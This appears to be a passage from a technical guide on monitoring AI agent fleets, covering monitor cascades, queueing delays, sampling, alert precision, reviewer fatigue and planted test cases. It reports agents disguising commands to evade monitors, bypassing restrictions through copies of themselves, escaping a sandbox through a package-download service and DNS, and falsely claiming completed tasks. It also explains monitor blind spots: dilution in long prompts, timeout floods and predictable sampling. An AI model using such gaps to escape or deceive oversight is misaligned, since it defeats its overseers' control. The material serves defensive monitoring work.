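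The second monitor's catch rate must come from a test on the cases that the first stage passes to it. If two monitors catch 95% and 90% of all harmful cases when each works alone, a cascade of them catches between 85% and 90%. It catches 90% only when the first stage misses no cases that the second would have caught.

Combining monitors with different weaknesses helps more when both read everything and either can raise an alarm. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmful cases. But running both on everything would cost $0.202 a trajectory, 17 times as much as the cascade, and reviewers would receive both monitors' false alarms.

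Real systems can get some of this benefit for less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two classifiers did. When the probe passes a case to the classifier, their final system therefore combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone. They think the cheap stage removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct ones.

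### Long inputs

A monitor tested on short inputs can fail badly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues hid short requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Missed in short prompts | Missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% |
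| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short passage | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the suspicious ones. A hundred suspicious tokens make up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token one. The probe in the last row avoids this by scoring passages of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. This can cause false alarms, since a longer text has more harmless passages that might score high. One related design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

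Training on long prompts also helped the attention probe, but made training 22 times more expensive. The example fleet's trajectories reach 200,000 tokens, much longer than most short tests. An operator should therefore measure recall at the lengths its agents reach, with the harmful step placed early, in the middle and late.

### Errors that the agent and the monitor share

In one of the AgentForesight runs, a managing agent had to say whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. It answered "Yes" without looking anything up, but the reference answer was "no". A monitor that would give the same answer might well find nothing wrong with the run, even if it read the run carefully.

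Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue for a separate auditor because an agent checking its own work uses the same parameters that produced the mistake, so it tends to have the same blind spots. The argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Their auditor scored 66.44, compared with 23.38 for a 7-billion-parameter model using a self-review method. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, had produced most of the runs, so the 7-billion-parameter model wasn't reviewing its own work. It also lacked the auditor's special training, which may explain much of the difference.

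A monitor from a different developer should help, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Evidence from outside the models, such as a test program's exit code or a bank's confirmation, is better because it doesn't depend on either model's judgment. The monitor should receive such results along with the agent's account of them.

### Reasoning text that tells the monitor less

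Many monitors also read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This can reveal a harmful plan before any tool call does. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. By monitorability, OpenAI means how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

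The finding doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on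 an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

A monitor's recall depends partly on the agent it watches. A large monitor model that caught 90% of one agent's harmful runs may catch fewer after the agent is upgraded, even if the monitor stays the same. Operators should measure recall again with each new agent model, with and without the agent's reasoning text. The measurement without it shows how much the monitor can catch from actions and tool results alone.

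## Checking actions before or after they run

In the phishing case, the threat-intelligence agent asks the mail system to add the attacker's address to the approved-sender list, and the system then releases the attacker's messages. Suppose the edit takes one second, the messages reach inboxes ten seconds later, and the first employee opens one five minutes after that. If the monitor takes 26 seconds to judge the edit, how much harm it can prevent depends on when it starts.

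### One action, three possible checks

With a synchronous check, the agent waits 26 seconds before the edit can run. If the monitor rejects the edit, the list stays unchanged and needs no repair.

A *concurrent check* is an asynchronous check that starts at the same time as the action. Its verdict also comes at 26 seconds, but by then the messages have been in people's inboxes for 15 seconds. The operator still has nearly five minutes to take the sender off the list and pull the messages back before anyone opens one. A monitor that took one second would finish before the messages arrived, so a fast concurrent check would work almost as well here as a synchronous one.

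An after-the-fact check begins once the run has ended. If the edit came five minutes into a 100-minute run, the check starts 95 minutes later, by which time the employee may have typed a password into the attacker's web page. The operator can still reset the password, correct the list, warn other staff and look for other agents that received the same email.

How late a check can run and still prevent harm depends on how long the action stays reversible. If deleted files sit in a recycle bin for 30 days, a check the next morning can prevent all the harm from a wrong deletion. The same check on a payment that becomes final in seconds can only detect the loss.

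Synchronous checks also have gaps. While a monitor spends 26 seconds reading a script, another agent could rewrite it, so the harness should use a hash to confirm that it runs the version the monitor read. The monitor also sees only the run so far, so it would miss the bias of the hiring agent described in the first section.

### What waiting costs the example fleet

In the timings given earlier, AgentForesight-7B took about one second per check and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 26. A one-second synchronous check lengthens each 60-second step in the example fleet to 61 seconds, so a run takes about 2% longer. A 26-second check lengthens each step to 86 seconds, so a run takes 43% longer and a 100-minute job takes 143 minutes. The fleet would then complete 30% fewer steps a day, and the operator would need 433 more agents to do the same work.

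Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the number of checks in progress at any moment:

*L* = *λW*

Here *λ* is the number of checks that arrive per second and *W* is the average time each one takes from arrival to verdict. The fleet produces 16.7 steps a second, so about 17 checks are in progress at once if each takes one second, and about 430 if each takes 26 seconds.

The figure of 430 applies to concurrent checks, because it assumes that the agents keep up their usual pace. If they have to wait for each verdict, they produce only 11.6 steps a second. About 300 checks are then in progress at any moment, so about 300 of the 1,000 agents are idle.

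### Why averages mislead

The earlier estimate of 17 H200 GPUs for AgentForesight-7B is slightly too low. At 1.03 seconds a check, the GPUs complete 16.5 checks a second, while the fleet produces 16.7 steps a second. If the agents don't wait for the checks, about 14,000 unchecked steps accumulate in a day, and by the end of the day the monitor is checking steps that are 14 minutes old.

Even a monitor with spare capacity makes some checks wait, because steps arrive unevenly. The simplest model has one monitor, steps that arrive at random, and checks whose length varies randomly around an average *S*. A new check finds on average *L* others ahead of it, and each of these still needs an average of *S*, so its own total time is

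*W* = *S*(1 + *L*)

By Little's law, *L* = *λW*. The product *λS* is the load *ρ*, the share of the time that the monitor is busy. Substituting gives *W* = *S* + *ρW*, and therefore

*W* = *S*/(1 − *ρ*)

When a monitor runs at 50% load, a check takes twice its service time from arrival to verdict. This rises to five times at 80% load and twenty times at 95%. At 80% load, adding 19% more agents quadruples the monitor's response time, and adding 25% more makes its backlog grow indefinitely.

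In this model, one check in a hundred takes more than 4.6 times the average. At 80% load, a one-second check takes five seconds on average, so an agent on a 100-step run can expect one wait of more than 23 seconds.

Many GPUs that share one queue do much better, because a check waits only when all of them are busy. Under the same assumptions about randomness, the example fleet would keep 22 GPUs about 78% busy, and the average check would take about 1.1 seconds. With 18 GPUs, the load would be 95% and the average check would take about two seconds.

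Sharing a queue doesn't help once steps arrive faster than all the GPUs together can check them. Twenty-two GPUs can check 21.4 steps a second, enough for about 1,280 agents. If another 1,000 agents start work and stop after ten minutes, the monitor falls behind by 12 steps a second during that time. At the end, about 7,200 steps are waiting, and a new step waits 5.6 minutes for its check. By then the employee in the phishing case has opened the message. The monitor needs about another 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

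Synchronous checks prevent this backlog because each agent can have only one check outstanding. Each of the 2,000 agents would instead slow to one step every 94 seconds.

Large swings in traffic are normal. Kavathekar's *Architecting AI Agent Auditing Systems in Agentforce* describes an audit system for AI agents at Salesforce, a business-software company, where traffic peaks sharply in business hours and is low at night. The system handles 20 million model interactions a month, a little under half the example fleet's load. It buffers incoming records and adjusts how fast it removes them from the buffer. This suits an audit trail because nobody is waiting for the record, but every second that a synchronous check spends in a buffer delays an agent.

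Load can also grow faster than an operator buys hardware. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its doubling rate on the same kind of spending measure. If the number of steps doubled monthly, a monitor at 80% load would reach its limit in about ten days. However, spending is only a rough guide to the number of steps, because longer contexts also raise spending.

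### When the monitor can't keep up

The operator has to decide in advance what happens to an action when no check is available in time.

| Response | Main danger | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Useful work stops | Fewer finished steps, and more timeouts and retries |
| Let it run unchecked | Harmful actions go through | Fewer verdicts than actions |
| Slow the agents, or start fewer | Urgent work waits with the rest | Tasks pile up before they start, while verdicts stay prompt |
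| Use a cheaper monitor | Recall falls | The cheaper monitor gives more of the verdicts and misses more planted test cases |

Blocking can make the overload worse because agents that retry a blocked action add more checks to the same queue. The harness should limit retries and have each retry reuse the check already in progress.

Letting actions run when the monitor falls behind is the hardest failure to notice, since the agents keep working at full speed and the number of alerts may fall. Suppose the operator lets an action run if no verdict arrives within ten seconds, and the monitor still finishes the late checks. In the single-monitor model with one-second checks, 14% of actions would run before their checks finished at 80% load, and 61% at 95% load. An attacker who knew about the time limit could flood the monitor with harmless work before attempting a harmful action.

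Slowing the agents is usually the best response to a lasting overload, because it reduces the load to what the monitor can handle without weakening the checks. A cheaper monitor is better for a short burst, provided the operator saves the steps for a full check later. Different actions can have different rules, so a payment may wait while a file search goes ahead.

The age of the oldest unchecked action is a better warning of a growing backlog than the average delay. If that age keeps rising, the monitor is falling behind, even if most of the recent checks were quick.

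### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, as described in March 2026, checked actions after they ran. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had processed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. The example fleet would produce about 2.2 million in that time. The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the monitor couldn't yet access.

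The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor also flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but this is an easy test, because a well-hidden attack might escape both the monitor and the employees.

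OpenAI reviewed runs within 30 minutes of completion and sent the more serious cases to people. On that schedule, a harmful first step in one of the example fleet's 100-minute runs could go unreviewed for almost 130 minutes, while the agent took 99 more steps.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that monitors did not run on the security evaluations where the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began. It describes monitoring coverage of internal coding agents before the incident as "a significant majority", which is vaguer than 99.9%. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's internal credentials on 11 July. On 19 July, a security system's alert about unusual use of credentials uncovered them. An internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related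 incident in July did not know how serious the problem was, which a fast monitor would not have fixed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that followed in August. Probes check every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the sequence of actions and the available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use.

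OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent in the example fleet could take 60 more steps in that hour. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company is also building software to end an evaluation if the people on call don't respond. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

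OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. For the example fleet, 20% of the agents' own bill would be about $4,100 a day, close to the earlier estimate for a large model that rereads each trajectory every ten steps with caching. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors.

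OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by late October had four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tunes the probes to miss less, even though this causes more false alarms, and also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they clear. The investigative agent can reconstruct events across the monitored agent's earlier context windows and run code in isolation to test the evidence. For sensitive workloads, the automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

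Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart. The harmful first step would then reach the reviewer within 30 minutes, instead of almost 130. If the August targets for alerts and decisions still apply, a pause could come 90 minutes after the step.

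OpenAI tested the new system on a replay of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the actual breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The replay favours the monitors because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that no independent validation has appeared.

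A real case in September is more persuasive, because nobody knew about it beforehand. During a training run, a model reached the internet through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, so the response took far longer than the detection. We can't tell from one success how often the monitors miss something.

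OpenAI now says it monitors all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as Astra. Its agents also do work outside these categories. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that in October METR, an AI safety research group, estimated that the monitors were set up to read only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents whose models matched or exceeded GPT-5.5.

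In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described how the company also tracks the flags during a training run to spot new kinds of misbehaviour and to help decide whether to continue or change the training. A flag that comes too late to stop an action can therefore still affect how the next model behaves.

### Deciding which actions must wait

Codex also has an auto-review mode, in which a second model examines each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs. The model blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. Other calls run without waiting for review. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined from the Hugging Face incident. All those runs came from a known attack, so the result doesn't show how many harmless calls auto-review would stop.

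Permissions are a rough guide to how dangerous an action is, since an agent may need no special permission to email a customer list to the wrong person. An operator can sort actions more carefully by how long each one stays reversible and how much damage it could do.

1. List the actions that each tool allows. Sort them by what the harness can observe, such as the tool, its arguments and the destination, and ignore the agent's own description of what it is doing.
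2. Estimate how long each action stays reversible in practice. This includes the time someone needs to undo it.
3. Estimate the worst plausible damage if nobody undoes the action in time.
4. Compare the time available with the monitor's slowest checks at the busiest hour. If serious harm could become permanent before the verdict, make the check synchronous. If there is enough time to undo the action, check it concurrently.
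5. Leave minor actions until the end of the run, but cap their total, because small payments add up.
6. Treat any new kind of action as serious until someone has sorted it.

The operator can often keep an action reversible for longer, which is cheaper than buying a faster monitor. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for two minutes, a 26-second check can run while the agent keeps working. Moving deleted files to a recycle bin also leaves time for a check.

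An operator can usually check work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, after it runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* takes a similar approach, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally. But this approach depends on the sandbox containing the agents. In July, the agents got out through a service meant for downloading software packages, and a simple list of actions would probably have classed their requests as routine downloads. An operator therefore also needs network controls that don't depend on how it classifies actions.

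Before a synchronous check approves an action, the harness should wait for any concurrent checks still running on earlier steps. Otherwise an agent could send an email based on a file that the monitor is about to flag.

The table applies the procedure to the example fleet's 1.44 million steps a day. The shares are assumptions. For each synchronous check, a large model reads the user's task and the last ten steps, about 20,000 tokens, and writes a 300-token verdict. At the prices used earlier, this costs $21.50 per 1,000 checks. The small classifier costs $0.86 per 1,000.

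| Actions | Share of steps | Check | Delay per run | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, reading and work in a sandbox | 80% | None until the run ends | None | None |
| Shared edits and internal messages that can be undone | 17% | Small classifier, concurrent | None | $211 |
| Payments, outside emails, permission changes and permanent deletions | 3% | Large model, synchronous | 78 seconds | $929 |
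| Every step | 100% | Large model reads the whole run at the end | None | $2,902 |
| Total | | | 78 seconds | $4,042 |

Using a large model to check every action before it ran would delay each run by 43 minutes and cost about $19,300 a day, even with caching. Sorting actions so that only some are checked before they run cuts the cost by almost four-fifths and the delay by 97%. It also reduces the number of synchronous checks in progress at once from about 300 to about 13. Most of the remaining cost comes from reading every run at the end. Replacing that with the $173 cascade from the previous section would bring the total down to about $1,300 a day but lower recall somewhat.

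The savings depend on how few actions need a synchronous check. If the share were 10% instead of 3%, each run would take 4 minutes and 20 seconds longer, and these checks would cost about $3,100 a day. Moving actions to a lower group saves money but can be risky, because the monitor may not check a wrongly sorted action until the run ends.

False alarms are also more disruptive when checks are synchronous. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the fleet's 43,200 daily synchronous checks, it would stop about 430 harmless actions a day, and each time the agent would have to either wait for a person to clear the action or find something else to do.

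## Choosing what share to check and how many alerts people can review

Reading every finished run costs $2,902 of the $4,042 a day in the plan above, so an operator who wants to save money will look there first. Reading one run in a hundred would cut that cost to $29 a day. How much protection the operator loses depends mainly on how often the harm occurs.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose *k* trajectories are harmful, the monitor reads a random share *s* of all trajectories, and its recall is *r*. The chance of catching any one harmful trajectory is *sr*, because the monitor has to both read it and recognise it. The chance of missing it is 1 − *sr*, and the chance of missing all *k* is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

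1 − (1 − *sr*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The table uses a recall of 90%.

| Harmful trajectories | 1% read | 10% read | All read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A 1% sample measures frequent problems well. If 5% of the example fleet's trajectories had the same fault, a month's sample would contain about 216 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. But if one trajectory in 100,000 leaked a customer database, the fleet would have about 53 leaks a year, and the sample would catch one every two years on average.

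The formula assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If a hundred runs all use the same trick, the monitor may recognise either all of them or none. The chance of catching at least one with a 1% sample is then 57%, and it cannot rise above 90% however many runs use the trick.

### Choosing which runs to read

Sampling has long been used to monitor web services. Google's Dapper traces requests as they pass through many servers. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that tracing every request slowed a web-search cluster by 16%, while tracing one in 16 or fewer had no measurable effect. The first production version traced one request in 1,024 on average. Network operators also sample with NetFlow, and may log only one packet in 1,000. Srikumar and Nguyen cite NetFlow as a precedent for agents.

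Tracing one request in 1,024 was enough for Google's busiest services, where any notable pattern appears thousands of times. That rate missed important events in quieter services, so Google began to set a target number of traces per unit of time, which means a quiet service traces a larger share of its requests. Dapper stores the probability of choosing each trace. A trace chosen with probability 1 in 1,024 counts as 1,024 requests and one chosen with probability 1 in 10 counts as ten, so engineers can still estimate totals when traces were sampled at different rates.

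Agents produce far fewer traces than web servers, but each one is much longer. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering sampling at 1,000 traces a second or more, and perhaps avoiding it at a few tens of small traces a second. The example fleet starts one trajectory every six seconds. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends sampling for most busy production systems but advises against it for agents. Since storage is cheap, the operator can keep the text of every run and have monitors and people read only a sample. If the sample reveals a problem, the operator can search the other runs until the retention period ends.

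The operator can choose the runs in several ways:

- *Random sampling* gives every run the same chance. It is the simplest way to find out how common a problem is.
- *Head sampling* decides when a run starts. This is cheap, and it lets the operator watch the chosen runs live, but nobody knows yet which runs will go wrong. tianpan.co's *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (2026) gives the example of a 30-step plan that fails subtly on step 27.
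- *Tail sampling* decides when a run ends, so it can favour runs with errors, blocked calls or unusually high costs.
- *Risk-weighted sampling* reads a larger share of the runs that look dangerous, either from the start (an agent that can make payments) or from what happened later.

OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, because the system has to hold each trace until it can decide whether to keep it. This is much less of a problem for the example fleet. With 1,000 runs in progress, each half finished on average, the system would hold about 400 MB of text.

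Risk weighting can catch many more harmful runs with the same small review budget. Suppose a score that costs little to run puts 10% of runs in a high-risk group that contains 80% of the harmful ones, and the operator can read 144 runs a day. Reading 144 at random catches 0.9% of harmful runs. Reading 130 from the high-risk group and 14 from the rest catches 6.5%, about seven times as many, but still misses more than nine in ten. An operator who read only the high-risk group would never learn which harmful runs the score had left out of it.

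Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested a score of this kind on customer-service agents. The score is based on signs that software can detect without a language model, such as a customer rephrasing a request or an agent repeating a failed tool call. Three experts read 100 runs chosen by the score, 100 long conversations and 100 random runs, without knowing how each had been chosen. They found 82% of the runs chosen by the score informative, compared with 74% of the long conversations and 54% of the random runs. The difference between the score and long conversations was not statistically significant, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. They counted a run as informative if a developer could learn something from it, whether or not the run was harmful. In the phishing case, no tool call failed and no user complained, so a score like this might well have ranked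 those runs near the bottom.

### Keeping both sides of an exchange

A monitor that samples each agent's trajectories independently can read one side of a conversation between agents and miss the other. If it reads 1% of trajectories at random, its chance of reading both sides of an exchange between two agents is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. For an incident that involves three trajectories, like a simple version of the phishing case, the chance of reading all three is one in a million.

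Sampling whole tasks avoids this. Sigelman and colleagues describe how Dapper does so when choosing which traces to keep in its central store. The system hashes the identifier shared by all parts of a trace, converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the whole trace if the number is below a threshold. An operator of agents can do the same with the original task's identifier. At a threshold of 0.01, the monitor reads all the trajectories of 1% of tasks, so it sees both sides of 1% of exchanges within a task, a hundred times as many as if it sampled trajectories independently at the same rate. Each server can decide on its own, and raising the threshold to 0.02 adds new tasks without dropping any.

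The hash needs a secret key, because an agent that could compute the hash would know when nobody was going to read its work. Sampling whole tasks also gives less precise estimates, because trajectories from the same task tend to share the same faults. If each task has four trajectories, a daily sample of 144 covers only 36 tasks. When agents working on different tasks exchange messages, the chance of reading both sides is still only 0.01%. With a complete record, the monitor can fetch the other side if the first looks wrong.

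### How many alerts are real

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per step or per trajectory. The table compares two monitors that each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, one that judges every step in the example fleet and one that judges each trajectory once. It assumes that one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, that both monitors catch 90% of those, and that a person takes ten minutes to review an alert.

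| Per day | Judges every step | Judges each trajectory once |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1.44 million | 14,400 |
| False alarms | 1,440 | About 14 |
| Time to review them | 240 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Harmful trajectories caught | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| False alarms per real one | About 11,000 | About 110 |

The monitor that judges every step makes 100 judgments per trajectory. If its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 9.5% of harmless trajectories at least once, so grouping the alerts by trajectory would reduce them only from 1,440 to about 1,370. Grouping usually helps more than this because real errors tend to cluster. An odd file or instruction can look suspicious at every step that mentions it.

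Even with one judgment per trajectory, fewer than 1% of alerts are real. The share of alerts that are real is called *precision*. If a share *π* of trajectories is harmful and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agents, uses the same formula. Here *πr* is 0.9 in 100,000 and *f* is about 100 in 100,000, so precision is 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalising this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, for detecting computer intrusions.

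A detector with a good test score can still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of runs, only 7.6% of the detector's alerts were real. With attacks in one run in 1,000, the calculated figure is 0.4%. At the 2% rate, the share of real alerts was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

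*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97–99% on a set in which 144 of 165 runs had failed, and points out that no real deployment fails that often. If one run in 100 failed, precision could be no higher than 9% at the paper's main false positive rate of 10%. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle.

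### How well people and models review alerts

Ten minutes per alert is too little time to read a full trajectory, which would take a person about ten hours in the example fleet, so the alert has to point to the steps that matter. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, says long agent transcripts are too large for experts to review consistently. The talk presents a tool that gives the reviewer a short account of the run and its key decisions, with links to the evidence.

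People can't review every flag from the largest fleets. Mint reports 100,000 transcripts a week for Anthropic, and at ten minutes each, those would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, so software has to do most of the sorting. OpenAI's internal monitor produced only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in its first five months, according to IT Brief UK. At the same pace, one person could review those in little more than an hour a day.

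Security teams have struggled for years with more alerts than they can review. Overloaded analysts tend to miss real attacks, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real company's network where six rules in one tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 63 people working full-time, and the company ran other tools as well.

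Uetz and colleagues rank the alerts, so that analysts can start at the top and stop when their time runs out. An alert ranks higher if its rule is severe or rarely fires, if the same machine triggers many alerts or several different rules within a short time, or if the alerts don't recur at regular intervals. Across eight datasets, this ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. It needs no training data and very little computing power. The data came from one company and four test environments, with staged attacks, so the result may not carry over to agents. Counting different rules still seems worth copying, because three different rules that fire on one agent within an hour are worth investigating, whereas thirty alerts about it from the same rule often mean that the rule is faulty.

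Teams also silence noisy rules by adding exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An operator can give each exception an expiry date so that someone has to justify renewing it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for their permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

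The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. They were approving requests in the middle of other work, so people whose whole job is to review alerts may do better. The decline over a session is still a warning for anyone who plans to show reviewers a hundred false alarms for each real one.

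Models can help sort alerts, but a larger model isn't always better. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for runs in which a customer-service agent claimed to have completed a task, such as a refund, when the database showed otherwise. A small classifier based on word counts caught 51% of these runs when it flagged 5% of all runs, 72% when it flagged 10%, and 89% when it flagged 20%. As it flagged more runs, its precision fell from 72% to 50% to 31%.

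The best large model caught only 13% of the runs with false claims when it flagged 10% of all runs, but comparing this with the classifier's result is unfair. The reported figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs contained false claims, against about 45% of the large model's. At 45%, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of those with false claims. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.64, and that measure doesn't depend on how common false claims are. The classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, though adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting recovered most of the loss.

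Some apparent false alarms are disagreements about the rules. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Five people labelled 100 runs and agreed unanimously on only 68. A model judge gave the same answer as the people on 67 of those 68. Across all 100 runs, the judge flagged nine of the 26 that the majority considered acceptable, but for eight of those nine, at least one person had flagged the run too. Reviewers therefore need a way to mark a case as unclear, and someone has to turn recurring unclear cases into written rules.

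### Working from a fixed budget

Suppose that each day the operator of the example fleet can spend $500 on reading finished runs and has eight hours of reviewers' time. The following procedure uses those limits to set what share of runs to check and the alert threshold.

1. Exempt the most dangerous actions from sampling. Those that need a synchronous check keep full coverage and a separate budget, which also has to pay for reviewing their false alarms.
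2. Convert review time into a number of alerts. Eight hours at ten minutes each is 48. Keep eight of these for test cases and plan for an average of 32 real and false alarms. The remaining eight absorb busy days.
3. Spend the model budget. At about $0.20 per run, $500 buys a full reading of 17% of runs. The cascade described earlier covers every run for $173, which leaves enough to read a random 12% of the runs that its cheap first stage clears.
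4. Set the threshold from the number of alerts. Run the monitors for an ordinary week, sort the week's 100,800 trajectories by score, and put the threshold at the 224th-highest score, which gives 32 alerts a day.
5. Measure recall at that threshold, for the monitors and for the reviewers separately, and multiply the two.
6. If the result is too low, pay for more review time or a better monitor, or take away some of the agents' permissions. Lowering the threshold without adding reviewers only lengthens the queue.
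7. Track the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Repeat the procedure whenever that share rises, or when the agents or monitors change.

If the cascade still had its assumed recall of 85.5% at this threshold, reviewers would see one real alert and roughly 260 false ones about every eight days. If they recognised 70% of the real ones, the whole system would catch 60% of harmful runs. The random readings add less than one percentage point to recall, but they can reveal a frequent kind of harm that the first stage misses.

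### Measuring recall with planted cases

Real harmful runs are too rare to measure recall, so the operator has to plant some. Operators usually copy real trajectories and change a few steps so that the agent appears to do something harmful, without ever running the harmful commands. The planted cases should cover different kinds of harm and different run lengths. The operator sends them through the same monitors as real runs and mixes the resulting alerts into the reviewers' queue without telling the reviewers which ones are planted. The operator also keeps a separate list of the planted cases so that an auditor doesn't later mistake one for a real incident.

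A clean result says less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

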